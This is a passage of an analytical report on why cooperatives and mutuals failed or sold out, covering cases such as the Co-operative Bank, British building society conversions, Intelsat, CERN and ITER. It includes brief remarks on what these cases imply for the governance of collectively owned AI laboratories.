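It is harder to say whether cautious managers would have saved the Pool. Fulton and Larson's *Overconfidence and Hubris* (2009) points out that western Canada's grain, dairy and poultry cooperatives have all disappeared, while dairy and poultry cooperatives did well in Québec. The Québec cases show that cooperatives could survive in Canadian farming, but the loss of every western grain cooperative suggests that upheaval in the grain industry would have put even a well-run Pool under severe pressure.

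### The Co-operative Group and its bank

The Co-operative Group is a British consumer cooperative that runs food shops and funeral homes. In June 2013 the Co-operative Bank, which the Group then wholly owned, announced that it was £1.5 billion short of the capital it needed. The rescue cut the Group's stake in the bank to 30 percent, and the Group lost £2.5 billion that year. The Group commissioned two inquiries. *Failings in management and governance* (Kelly, 2014) examined the bank, and *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (Myners, 2014) examined the Group.

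Kelly traced much of the damage to the bank's merger in August 2009 with Britannia, a building society with more than twice the bank's assets. The bank wanted Britannia's branches and personal customers, but it also acquired £3.7 billion of corporate loans, mostly on commercial property, after only a cursory check of their quality. It allowed £284 million for future losses on them, but by June 2013 it had written off £802 million. A failed computer system added almost £300 million to the shortfall, and the bank set aside another £269 million to compensate customers to whom it had mis-sold insurance. Meanwhile, its managers were negotiating to buy 632 more branches from Lloyds.

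The recession hurt the bank's borrowers, and regulators were demanding more capital from every bank. The Co-operative Bank's requirement rose from £1.9 billion in 2009 to £3.4 billion in January 2013, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. Kelly concluded that the bank had no control over the recession but had some control over the higher requirement, which also reflected the regulator's doubts about how the bank managed risk. Neville Richardson, who ran Britannia and then the merged bank, disputed this account. He told Parliament that the property loans were in reasonable condition when he left in 2011. Kelly answered that without the merger the bank would never have held such risky loans.

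In October 2010, managers gave the bank's directors a plan that relied on persuading bondholders to accept new terms. The managers warned in an appendix that if the bank repaid the bonds instead, it would lose £213 million the following year and its capital would fall below the expected level. The board did not respond. Kelly thought the directors either hadn't understood the warning or hadn't seen the importance of something in an appendix. The Bank of England's *PRA censures Co-operative Bank for serious risk management and transparency failings* (2015) reports that the bank was also not open with regulators between 2009 and 2013.

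Ordinary members had almost no chance of finding out. The Group had about 8.1 million members, and just under 3 percent voted in 2013. They could vote only for local committees, whose 600 or so members chose the seven regional boards and 15 of the 20 directors on the Group's board. A new member needed at least five years to reach the Group's board, and Myners counted only about 35 people eligible for the 15 seats. Members could not attend the Group's general meetings or vote on large acquisitions. None of the 15 directors had held a senior job in a bank. The Group's board rarely challenged the bank, and when it did, it usually asked about cooperative values.

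These rules were partly a defence against demutualization. An outsider had tried to take over the Group's predecessor in 1997. The long route to the board was meant to keep out people who wanted to join the Group and then sell it, but it kept out all other newcomers too. Insiders earned between £18,000 and £44,000 in 2013 for their various posts, and Myners thought that such benefits gave them a reason to resist reform. They could also prevent it, because each of the seven regions voted as a block and three or four were enough to stop any rule change.

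The Group suffered from decision paralysis as well as weak supervision. As early as 1958, a commission had urged Britain's consumer cooperatives to hire professional managers and close unprofitable businesses. Local societies refused to give up their independence, and the cooperatives' share of the food trade fell from about 20 percent in the early 1950s to 4.4 percent in 2000. Although elected members could delay reform for decades, they approved the Britannia merger with little detailed discussion.

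Myners thought expert directors would have done better, and proposed replacing the elected directors with experienced outsiders, whom all members could vote on each year. He also proposed a members' council of about 50. But the bank's own board already included a few experienced bankers, and they did not prevent the collapse. Kelly also notes that several British banks of similar size failed or needed rescuing, so inexperienced cooperators cannot be the whole explanation. In the University of Warwick's *Co-operative Group had poor strategic direction and made bad choices*, the economist John Thanassoulis objected that independent directors would be "almost unassailable" if members had no seats on the board. The reform might strengthen supervision of the managers but leave members unable to supervise the directors.

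### Fagor and the limits of shared losses

Fagor Electrodomésticos grew out of the first Mondragon cooperative and made cookers, refrigerators and washing machines. It expanded abroad with borrowed money and bought the French appliance maker Brandt in 2005. Three years later Spain's housing boom ended, and demand for kitchen appliances fell because fewer people were buying new homes.

The Mondragon cooperatives pool part of their profits and losses and pay into common funds, so that a struggling cooperative does not have to cut jobs at once. They supported Fagor for several years, while its own members accepted pay cuts. In autumn 2013 Fagor asked for roughly €170 million more. The other cooperatives refused because they did not believe this would be enough to save it, and Fagor filed for insolvency in November. Many of its worker-members moved to jobs in other Mondragon cooperatives or retired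 early, but they lost the savings in their capital accounts. Employees of its foreign subsidiaries were not members and had no claim to those jobs.

Sharing losses can carry a sound cooperative through a bad year, but it also lets an unsound one postpone painful decisions at the expense of others in the group. The Wolverhampton locksmiths had only their own reserves to use up, whereas Fagor could draw on other cooperatives until they voted to stop. Their refusal probably protected the rest of the group. Unlike the Pool's farmers, Fagor's members worked in the business and had already taken lower pay, so they knew it was in trouble even if they could not judge whether the Brandt purchase had been a mistake.

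### Five factors, and how far they fit

Couchman and Fulton (2015), in *When Big Co-ops Fail*, looked for common causes in the failures of the Pool, the Co-operative Group and others, including Austrian banks and German shops. They proposed a sequence of five factors. Leaders start to see the cooperative's identity as a burden. Members then elect unsuitable directors, who appoint managers with little respect for cooperation. The board stops supervising those managers, who become overconfident and finally attempt a round of mergers and acquisitions to delay collapse.

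| Factor | Wheat Pool | Co-operative Group |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation seen as a problem | Little direct evidence | Directors appealed to cooperative values constantly |
| Unsuitable people | The board chose a chief executive who moved fast, knowing he would need restraint | The bank's chairman lacked suitable experience |
| Weak oversight | Directors relied on managers to assess the managers' own plans | Directors did not respond to the warning about capital |
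| Overconfidence | Managers assumed that competitors would not build | Managers took on a merger, a new computer system and another purchase together |
| A last round of deals | The buying spree began while the Pool still led its market | The merger and the bid for Lloyds branches came before the bank recognized the crisis |

The first and last factors fit these crises badly. Couchman and Fulton think the other four factors stem from disbelief in cooperation, but Myners complained that the Group's elected members invoked their values to avoid criticism. The deals did more to cause the crises than to postpone them.

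A more basic objection is that a grain company and a bank have so little in common that whether they failed for the same reason is largely a matter of judgement. "Overconfidence" can describe both building too many elevators and accepting a bad loan book, and it is easy to find once we know the outcome. Fulton also co-wrote the study of the Pool, so the agreement between the two works is not independent confirmation.

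The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show whether cooperatives that made large acquisitions failed more often than those that didn't. Suppose that 10 of 100 cooperatives fail, and 8 of those 10 had made a large acquisition. If 36 of the 90 survivors had made one too, 18 percent of the buyers failed, compared with 4 percent of the others, and acquisitions appear risky. If 72 of the survivors had made one, the failure rate is 10 percent in both groups, and knowing that a cooperative made an acquisition does not help predict whether it will fail.

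*Cooperative Conversions, Failures and Restructurings* (Fulton and Hueth, 2009) covers 13 North American farm cooperatives and, in two industries, mentions a similar cooperative that survived. The Rice Growers Association of California failed, while the Farmers' Rice Cooperative, which concentrated on bulk handling and processing, became a strong competitor. Tri Valley Growers, a Californian fruit and tomato canner, went bankrupt, while Pacific Coast Producers survived. The survivors had stayed focused on serving members, whereas the cooperatives that failed had pursued bold new strategies. There are only two pairs, and Fulton and Hueth knew the outcomes when they compared them. Still, each pair shared an industry and a form of ownership, so neither factor alone can explain why one cooperative failed and the other survived.

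Four of the 13, including the Pool, went bankrupt or converted to investor ownership because of poor results. Fulton and Hueth found bad management or outdated operations in all four, though they admit that this is almost true by definition. Most of the badly managed cooperatives also had boards that supervised poorly. All four had borrowed heavily to expand beyond handling crops into other businesses, and in three of them the members could not supply enough capital for the expansion. Pejovich predicted this combination of too little member capital and too much debt, but he expected members with short horizons to vote for it, whereas here managers seem to have pushed for the borrowing. At least three of the 13 cooperatives also had fraud or misleading accounts, which would have misled even attentive members.

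More recent work gives greater weight to the economy. Co-op News' *Post mortem study of co-op failure* describes a 2026 essay by the Argentine economist Ricardo Gerardi, who argues that failure rarely has a single cause. El Hogar Obrero, founded as a housing cooperative in 1905, had become one of Argentina's largest service companies when the government opened the economy to cheap imports in the early 1990s. Its shops soon became unviable. Gerardi also blames centralized leadership, a lack of contingency plans and poor information reaching its board. Another Argentine cooperative, Cooperativa Obrera, survived a later crisis, in which the government converted dollar deposits into devalued pesos. It absorbed the losses itself and kept its members' trust. Because the two cooperatives faced different shocks, the comparison doesn't prove that better governance would have saved El Hogar Obrero.

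### Managers or large members?

The most common failure in these histories is capture by managers whom the members could not supervise. The Pool is the clearest example. Its managers controlled it at the members' expense, mainly because they were sure they were right. Fulton and Larson's account gives no sign that they enriched themselves. Every farmer had one vote, outside investors had none, and nobody has shown that large farmers steered the acquisitions.

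The Co-operative Group is a less clear example of capture, because two small groups controlled different things. Managers made the large financial decisions, and a few hundred elected members controlled the seats whose holders should have challenged them. The largest members, the independent societies that traded with the Group, held five seats and 22 percent of the votes, but neither inquiry blames them for the bank's losses. The case for capture at Fagor is weak, because a collapsing market, heavy debt and the members' wish to keep their jobs explain much of its failure without it.

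Tri Valley Growers is a partial exception. It paid tomato and olive growers more than their crops would have earned separately, and fruit growers less. Most of the fruit growers had nowhere else to sell, so they stayed. The arrangement hid the losses on tomatoes, and the cooperative kept investing in tomatoes until it went bankrupt. The tomato and olive growers gained at the fruit growers' expense, much as the large growers in Maharashtra gained at the expense of other members.

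Maharashtra's sugar cooperatives stayed in business, so they would not appear in a collection of collapses. Large members who profit from a cooperative want it to survive, whereas overconfident managers can bankrupt it within a few years. Capture by managers seems to be the more common cause of collapse, but capture by large members could be just as common among cooperatives that are still trading.

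A collectively owned AI laboratory that ran short of capital would risk the Pool's version of the problem. Its members could raise money for chips by selling non-voting shares while keeping every vote. But they would then supervise managers who had far more money to spend and whose technical proposals few of the directors could check. The investors, who had the most to lose, would have no say.

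## Case histories of members selling their cooperative

Members can also lose a cooperative that is doing well, by voting to sell it. This happened on the largest scale among Britain's building societies, which are mutuals that take savings from their members and lend the money to members buying homes. Ten of the 15 largest left mutual ownership between 1989 and 2000, as Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell report in *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies*, and only successful, profitable societies converted.

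### How a building society becomes a bank

Before 1986, members owned their building society's reserves mostly in theory. They could dissolve the society if three-quarters of them, holding two-thirds of the shares, agreed in writing, but in practice societies closed only when they failed and had to merge. In *Mutuality and Corporate Governance*, Cook, Deakin and Hughes (2001) argue that this prevented conflict between savers and borrowers, because neither group could expect to profit from the reserves.

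The Building Societies Act 1986 let a society transfer its business to a company. The Prudential Regulation Authority's guide to the Act, *Transfer procedures* (2015), sets out the steps. The board agrees terms with an existing company or a new one formed for the purpose, and recommends them to the members. Savers and borrowers vote separately. If both approve, the regulator checks the procedure but may not consider whether the terms are fair. Savings accounts become bank deposits of the same value, and members can receive shares in the new bank or, in a takeover, cash. For five years nobody may normally own more than 15 percent of a newly formed bank, which protects it from takeover.

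A conversion or takeover needs a simple majority of borrowers' votes and three-quarters of savers' votes. *Establishment, Incorporation and Constitution of Building Societies* (1995), the schedule of the Act that governed these votes, also required a 20 percent turnout among savers for a conversion. For a takeover, half of all qualified savers had to vote yes, unless those in favour held 90 percent of the savings. HM Treasury's *The Building Societies (Transfer Resolutions) Order 1997* (1997) then raised the required turnout for conversions to 50 percent.

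| Savers' vote in a society with 1,000,000 qualified savers | Fewest yes votes that could pass it |
|---|---|
| Conversion, until December 1997 | 150,000 |
| Conversion, since December 1997 | 375,000 |
| Takeover by an existing company | 500,000 |

Under the first rule, 15 percent of savers could convert a society if most of the others didn't vote. Eight of the ten societies had already converted when the stricter rule took effect.

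### The building societies that left

The Building Societies Association lists what became of them.

| Society | How it left mutual ownership | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | Converted in 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | Lloyds took it over in 1995 | Its branches went to TSB in 2013 |
| National & Provincial | Abbey National took it over in 1996 | It passed to Santander with Abbey |
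| Alliance & Leicester | Converted in 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Halifax | Converted in 1997 | It merged with Bank of Scotland; Lloyds took over the merged bank in 2009 |
| Woolwich | Converted in 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Bristol & West | Bank of Ireland took it over in 1997 | It stopped accepting new mortgage customers in 2009 |
| Northern Rock | Converted in 1997 | The government nationalized it in 2008 |
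| Birmingham Midshires | Halifax took it over in 1999 | It is now part of Lloyds |
| Bradford & Bingley | Converted in 2000 | The government nationalized its mortgages in 2008; Santander got its savings business |

Parliament had tried to keep speculators out by reserving priority rights to shares for people who had been members for two years. Abbey National tested this rule in court before it converted. The judge called the point "very obscure" and allowed the society to give free shares to newer members too. Speculators, known as "carpetbaggers", could now open accounts, often with £100, at societies they expected to convert. Some joined several societies and campaigned for conversion. Calling a special meeting required the support of at most 100 members, so a small group could force conversion onto the agenda.

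Boards had started every earlier departure from mutual ownership. A senior manager at Halifax said that members would find most arguments for conversion arcane, and that only the release of value would convince them. Managers could also gain financially. When Lloyds took over Cheltenham & Gloucester, the chief executive stood to receive share options worth four times his basic salary. As Cook and colleagues concede, such gains do not prove that a conversion was a bad idea, but they make the board's recommendation less trustworthy.

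At Bradford & Bingley, the pressure to convert came from members. In April 1999, 62 percent of those voting backed conversion against the board's advice, although 60 percent of the borrowers who voted wanted to stay mutual. The result fell short of the legal threshold, but the board gave way and began the formal conversion process. Supporters had expected an average payout of £2,000. The average member received 250 shares, worth £610 after their first day of trading.

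### Northern Rock

Northern Rock's assets grew from £15.8 billion at the end of 1997 to £101 billion at the end of 2006. Its customers' savings grew much more slowly, so it borrowed from other banks and sold packages of its mortgages to investors. Those savings fell from 63 percent of its funding to 22 percent. It could not have let the share fall that far as a building society, because the law requires societies to raise at least half their funds from individual members.

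In August 2007, bad debts in the American mortgage market made banks reluctant to lend to each other, and Northern Rock could no longer renew its own borrowing. It asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The BBC reported this on the evening of 13 September, and savers were queuing outside branches the next day. They withdrew £4.6 billion, about a fifth of all deposits, before the Treasury guaranteed their money. They withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the government did not let the bank fail because insolvency would have locked savers out of their accounts for months and might have cost taxpayers between £2 billion and £10 billion. No private bidder offered acceptable terms, and the government took ownership in February 2008.

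The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* blamed Northern Rock's failure on the directors' "reckless business model" and on a regulator that had failed in its duty. It is less clear how far conversion was responsible. Northern Rock's chief executive said it had been growing by about 20 percent a year for 17 years, so it must have been expanding rapidly for several years as a mutual. Conversion removed the limit on how it could finance that growth. Shiwakoti and colleagues found that the converted societies as a group also moved to riskier funding and lending, and their capital weakened.

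Staying mutual did not guarantee caution. Britannia's members voted against conversion, yet its commercial property loans later helped to ruin the Co-operative Bank. The restrictions on building societies limited their dependence on other banks' money but did not ensure that managers judged loans well.

None of the ten societies survives as an independent bank, but not all of them failed. Barclays bought Woolwich long before the crisis, and shareholders may sell because the price is good. Virgin Money bought the healthy part of Northern Rock in 2012. In 2024 Nationwide, the largest remaining building society, bought Virgin Money without asking its own members to vote on the purchase.

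### What customers paid afterwards

Heffernan (2005), in *The effect of UK building society conversion on pricing behaviour*, compared monthly interest rates at converted and remaining societies from 1995 to 2001. Conversion led to permanently lower deposit rates and higher mortgage rates.

A survey cited by Cook and colleagues found that in 1999 the gap between what building societies charged borrowers and what they paid savers was half a percentage point narrower than at the large commercial lenders. A borrower with a £50,000 mortgage who bore the whole half point would pay an extra £250 a year, which would use up a £1,000 windfall in four years. Another estimate they quote also puts the typical break-even time for borrowers at four years. A carpetbagger with £100 in savings who bore the whole half point would lose 50p a year.

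The Building Societies Association partly funded Cook and colleagues' research, but Heffernan's results point the same way. The remaining societies were under pressure to show members the benefits of mutuality, which may explain part of the gap. If so, the threat of conversion helped their customers.

There is less evidence that conversion cut costs. Building societies already spent less per pound of income than commercial banks between 1970 and 1994. In American property insurance, by contrast, investor-owned companies controlled costs better than mutuals within their own lines of business.

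### Visa and Mastercard

Visa and Mastercard were consortia of competing banks, which made joint ownership a legal liability. Both networks barred member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. The US Justice Department sued in 1998, and a federal court ruled in 2001 that these bans broke antitrust law. Retailers sued separately over debit cards, and the networks settled in 2003 for about $3 billion.

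Another dispute concerned the fee that a shop's bank pays to the customer's bank on each purchase. Banks that mainly issue cards want a higher fee than banks that mainly serve shops. Because competing banks owned the networks that set the fee, retailers could call it price-fixing. That claim would be harder to make if an independent board answering to outside investors set the fee.

Mastercard listed its shares in May 2006 and raised about $2.4 billion. It kept $650 million, partly to deal with legal challenges, and used the rest to buy back shares from its member banks. Visa followed in March 2008, raising about $18 billion in what was then the largest initial public offering in American history. It set aside $3 billion for lawsuits and paid much of the remainder to its member banks. Neither sale, therefore, had much to do with a need for capital. The banks sold mainly to reduce their legal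 exposure and to collect the value of networks they could keep using as customers.

Both companies have prospered, so the sales did not harm them or, as far as one can tell, the members who sold. Retailers kept suing over fees after the sales, and in 2024 the Justice Department accused Visa of illegally monopolizing debit card payments. Investor ownership is a partial defense against a charge of collusion, but not against a charge of monopoly.

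A consortium of rival AI companies would run a similar legal risk if its members jointly set a model's price or agreed to delay its release. Selling the consortium to investors would reduce that risk by ending the collective control it was set up to provide. Governments could avoid that loss of control by exempting joint safety decisions from antitrust law, though companies might then use safety as a pretext for limiting competition.

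### The New York Stock Exchange

Until 2006, the New York Stock Exchange belonged to the owners of its 1,366 seats, which carried the right to trade there. Some owners worked on the trading floor, while others leased their seats to traders and lived on the rent. Electronic trading divided them, because it threatened the floor traders' work but could make the exchange more valuable.

In December 2005 the members of the New York Stock Exchange voted by more than 95 percent to merge with Archipelago, an electronic exchange, and become a listed company. Owners received $300,000 in cash and about 80,000 shares in the new company for each seat. Earlier that year a seat had sold for less than $1 million, and the shares alone were soon worth several times as much.

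Hart and Moore's theory rules out payments from the winners of a decision to the losers. Here the shares worked roughly like such payments, because a floor trader who owned a seat gained as an investor what they might lose as a trader. Traders who leased their seats could lose the same work but received no shares.

Baris Serifsoy studied 28 stock exchanges and found no support for the idea that outside ownership makes them more efficient. Serifsoy suggested that the gains from listing go mainly to the exchange's own staff and a few large financial firms, at the expense of small local brokers. Battilani and Schröter describe this study in *Demutualization and its Problems*, but note that other research on exchanges disagrees and do not take a side.

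### Why so many members sold at the same time

The business historians Battilani and Schröter trace the modern wave of conversions from the United States to Britain and Australia, and later to Canada, South Africa and Japan. In one set of American insurance data, conversions rose from 21 in the 1980s to 51 in the 1990s. The two historians group the explanations for the conversions into five categories.

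- Cooperatives copied investor-owned firms, often after hiring managers with the same training.
- The ideas that favoured privatizing state companies also favoured conversion.
- Managers expected to gain at the members' expense.
- In former socialist countries, people associated cooperatives with the old regime. Over 100 million people there were affected by the break-up of collective farms.
- Members or managers thought the cooperative form was inefficient or held back growth.

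Battilani and Schröter conclude that cooperatives converted more for ideology than for efficiency, since many others raised outside capital without giving up their cooperative status. But the studies they survey have mixed results on efficiency. One study of 205 American savings institutions found that conversion improved efficiency, while another found no improvement among insurers that converted in the 1980s and 1990s.

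Changes in the law explain the timing of conversions better than ideology or efficiency does. Conversions usually followed legislation that permitted them, and often the same legislation exposed mutuals to more competition. In 1988 New York lifted its 66-year ban on insurers converting, and by late 1990 Equitable Life, one of the country's largest life insurers, had announced plans to convert.

### Defences against a sale

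Britain's old rules on dissolving a building society worked much like an asset lock for over a century, until Parliament removed them. An AI consortium founded by treaty would have even less protection, because its member states could rewrite the treaty themselves if they all wanted to sell.

Once conversion was legal, societies had to build their own defences. The most common was the charitable assignment, which Nationwide adopted in 1997. Anyone who joined after that had to sign over any future windfall to charity. Existing members kept their rights, so the defence took time to work. If a tenth of the members left each year and new ones replaced them, 48 percent would still be entitled to a payout after seven years, and 35 percent after ten. If the newcomers' share had gone to the older members instead of charity, each older member would have had more to gain from a sale as time passed.

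Nationwide's members narrowly rejected a proposal to convert in 1998, before the charitable assignment could have had much effect. No building society has converted since 2000. Shiwakoti and colleagues credit the charitable assignments, but also note that most of the remaining societies are too small to become independent banks. The higher turnout rule and the disappointing payout at Bradford & Bingley may also have helped prevent conversions, and these effects can't be separated.

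In 2021 the insurer LV= asked its members to approve a sale to the investment firm Bain Capital. The sale failed because only 69 percent of those voting said yes, and the rules required 75 percent. According to Co-op News, a parliamentary inquiry into the plan called for new ways to protect the assets left by earlier members.

### The case for letting members sell

Converting a mutual into a shareholder-owned company does not guarantee better supervision of its managers. Northern Rock's five years of takeover protection ended in 2002, but its shareholders did not stop the directors from taking the risks that destroyed it. Supporters of conversion argue that shareholders supervise managers better than a mutual's members do, because a large shareholder has good reason to study the accounts and a badly run company risks a takeover. The Co-operative Group is an example of how weak members' supervision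 can be.

A better argument is that members should be free to choose. If they own the society, it seems odd to forbid them to sell it, and many had more use for £1,000 at once than for a slightly cheaper mortgage. Co-op News' *The big bang; how demutualisation of building societies failed* objects that the payouts overrode past and future members' claims to the reserves. But present members also benefit from those reserves if the society stays mutual, because the reserves make their loans cheaper. The stronger objection is that many voters did not know what they were giving up. According to the trade paper Professional Adviser, a parliamentary group that looked into past conversions reached this view and called for an independent assessment before each vote.

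Halifax, Northern Rock and other societies gave the need for capital as their most prominent reason for converting. A mutual can keep its profits or borrow, but it cannot sell ordinary shares. According to Bright Law's *Demutualisation of building societies and financial mutuals in UK*, another parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2004 that the drive for new capital was the main cause of conversions. The societies' behaviour suggests otherwise. Analysts found in 1999 that the societies that converted had been better capitalized than the rest, and that all the converted societies then aimed to reduce their capital ratios. American research on insurers is divided. One study found that mutuals with more spare cash were more likely to convert, while another, of 72 conversions, concluded that the firms needed more capital to sustain their business.

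The argument for selling is much stronger for a frontier AI laboratory because it needs so much capital. Building society members could refuse to sell and still have a sound lender, but members of an AI collective might have to choose between accepting outside investors and letting their model fall behind.

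## Case histories of technology consortia owned by states and firms

Governments and large companies can raise far more money than farmers or savers, and some have built advanced technology together. Intelsat launched communications satellites, CERN runs particle accelerators, ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor, Airbus makes airliners, and SWIFT carries payment messages between banks. Intelsat and Airbus became ordinary companies in 2001. CERN, ITER and SWIFT still belong to their members. ITER is about eighteen years behind its original schedule.

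### How Intelsat began

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. It chose to share one mainly because it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union, which was ahead in the space race. It also needed foreign governments to accept ground stations on their territory. Gleason, a US official, later called the result, Intelsat, a "treaty-based international cooperative". Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends copying parts of Intelsat for AI, points out that it took only two years to set up. COMSAT, a private company Congress had created for the purpose, represented the United States and managed the satellites.

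The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member a quota, based on its expected use, that set its share of costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 percent, but the quotas in the treaty add up to 100 only with 61.0.) Quotas shrank as more countries joined, but the newcomers' combined original quotas could not exceed 17 percent. The American share therefore could not fall below 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6 percent.

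COMSAT could decide routine matters alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, the United States, held. The other members together could not reach that total, so the United States had a veto, but it also needed allies. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the margin for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 votes.

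| Who votes with the United States | Extra votes | Enough at first? | Enough after 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Australia, Canada and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

The European members together held 30.5 percent of the votes. As a bloc they could delay these decisions for two months, but they could not stop them if Australia, Canada and Japan sided with the United States. They could lose even the power to delay once newcomers held about 4.4 percent, because the newcomers and those three countries could then supply the 12.5 percent without any European support. According to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously. The weights may still have mattered, since a member that expects to lose a vote has good reason to settle beforehand.

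The rules dealt with free-riding well. Users paid for their satellite links, and part of that money went to members as a return on their investment. If the system cost more than $200 million, a member could refuse to pay its share of the excess without holding up the project, because other members could pay it instead and take over the corresponding votes.

Intelsat also avoided dividing the work by nationality. It had to buy the best equipment at the best price, and it spread contracts among members in proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable. Its first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 its network covered every inhabited continent.

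### Why Intelsat's members gave it up

The United States had won favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The new talks began in 1969 and took more than two years. The resulting treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), came into force in February 1973. Board votes still depended on use of the satellites, but no member could cast more than 40 percent of them. COMSAT also lost management of the satellites after a transition that ended in 1979.

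The new voting rule limited any single member's veto by letting a major decision pass in either of two ways. The first required at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 percent could block it alone. The second required all but three board members, regardless of how many votes they held. On a board of about twenty, the United States therefore needed three other members to join it to block a decision that everyone else supported.

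Intelsat's pricing caused more trouble than its voting. It charged the same for a given service on busy and quiet routes, which kept service affordable for small countries at the expense of large ones. If a link costs 60 to provide across the Atlantic and 140 between two small countries, and both customers pay 100, the Atlantic customer could save 40 by using a separate satellite. Pirrong described the same problem in financial exchanges.

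*The Great Satellite Shootout* (Cowhey and Aronson, 1985) describes how large members partly left Intelsat. The treaty allowed separate systems only if they did Intelsat no "significant economic harm". European telephone ministries argued that their own system would cause no such harm, because without it they would not use satellites at all. Intelsat's board accepted this argument, and by 1985 it had approved five regional systems. In 1983 an American company, Orion, applied for permission to launch a competing transatlantic service. Intelsat's member states voted unanimously against it, but the US government went on to encourage competitors. *INTELSAT* (Levy, 1975) had already observed that a single agency could not accommodate all the political interests that new uses of satellites brought.

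By the 1990s Intelsat faced competition from fibre-optic cables and private satellite companies. According to *Telecommunications* (GAO, 2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, Intelsat's own decision-makers thought that intergovernmental decisions had become too slow for the market. Competitors complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. In 2000 Congress made its access to the American market conditional on privatization. In July 2001 Intelsat, which had almost 150 member countries, transferred its satellites to a private company, and members received shares in proportion to their investment. A small intergovernmental body remained to monitor service to poorer countries. In 2025 SES, a competitor, bought the company for $3.1 billion (SES, 2025).

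Intelsat's early rules prevented free-riding and deadlock. Intelsat demutualized only after its network had achieved its original purpose and its customers had alternatives, much as the stock exchanges did. GAO describes slow decisions that look like a mild form of decision paralysis, although none of GAO's sources measured how long decisions took.

It is harder to judge whether some members captured Intelsat. The United States dominated it openly in the early years and paid for its votes. But COMSAT, which represented the United States, managed the satellites and also had the largest vote in evaluating that management. *Satellite communications*, a thesis on the years from 1961 to 1975, argues that the dominant members deliberately held the technology back. Intelsat's rapid growth in capacity counts against this. But Cowhey and Aronson report that its low-power satellites needed large, expensive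 ground stations. More powerful satellites could have reached small dishes on customers' roofs and bypassed the local telephone network. Most of Intelsat's members were telephone companies, which had a reason to prefer the design that kept customers dependent on them.

### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, and by 2025 it had 25 members. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member one vote but sets contributions by national income, so a large country pays many times more than a small one for the same formal influence. Most decisions need a simple majority, but budgets and new programmes need two-thirds.

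Several of its rules address problems that weaken cooperatives. A state that joins late must pay towards equipment the others have already bought, which works as an entry fee. A member that falls far enough behind on its payments loses its vote. Members may opt out of some programmes, and then they neither pay for them nor vote on most questions about them. This option limits the differences among owners that Hansmann warned about.

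CERN is not allowed to do military work and must publish its results, so its members have no secrets to guard and little to sell. Physicists in non-paying countries can read the results too, so Olson's theory of collective action would predict that members underfund CERN. Members presumably keep paying because they also get benefits outsiders don't, such as contracts for their companies and easier access for their scientists. An AI consortium with a valuable model could not publish its results as CERN does without giving the model away.

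Equal votes have not made CERN's members equally powerful. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members, well over two-thirds, voted to build the Large Hadron Collider. Germany and Britain, two of the largest contributors, held out for better terms, and the others did not overrule them. The council approved the project that December after France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory and benefit most from its spending, offered extra money. CERN's *Our Governance* still describes the aim as a consensus close to unanimity. The two-thirds rule may ease bargaining by discouraging small members from holding out, but it does not let them force a large member to pay.

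In the 1960s, CERN's plan for a new accelerator stalled because several member states wanted it on their own territory. The project went ahead in 1971 after the physicist John Adams proposed building it next to the existing laboratory, so that none of the competing states got the site.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider also started about three years late, in 2008, and cost substantially more than planned. But it worked, and in 2012 experiments there discovered the Higgs boson, which had been predicted in the 1960s. CERN now wants a larger collider that would cost about €16 billion, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026). Feresin's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (2026) reports that the funding is still unsettled, although the scientific case is settled.

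Ownership by a single government might not be safer than joint ownership. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls that the US Congress cancelled a giant American collider in 1993, after construction had begun. One legislature could end that project, whereas a country that wants to leave CERN must give notice, and the others can carry on without it.

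### ITER

ITER has a similar scientific purpose but a much worse record. In 2006 China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to build a fusion reactor in southern France that should produce ten times as much power from fusion as it uses to heat its fuel. The European Union pays about 45 percent of the construction cost and the others pay about 9 percent each. Votes follow roughly the same proportions, but rosehadshar lists many decisions that must be unanimous, including the budget, the choice of director-general and changes to cost sharing.

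The choice of a site for ITER, the international fusion reactor project, was deadlocked for about eighteen months because France and Japan both wanted to host it. Japan gave way in 2005 in return for the right to propose the first director-general and a larger share of jobs and contracts than its contribution would have earned.

ITER's members contribute mostly finished parts instead of money, because they want their own industries to learn how to make them. Each member places its contracts through a national agency. Factories in Europe and South Korea made the nine steel sections of a single vacuum chamber, and some sections arrived with edges too uneven to weld as planned. In 2022 the French nuclear regulator withheld permission to join the sections, and ITER had to take apart work it had already done.

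Contributing components instead of money also discourages members from accepting sensible changes. Suppose a new design for one component would cost its supplier an extra 20 and save the rest of the project 100. A laboratory with its own money would pay the 20. At ITER, one member bore the cost and the other six got most of the saving, so that member had reason to refuse or to demand something in return.

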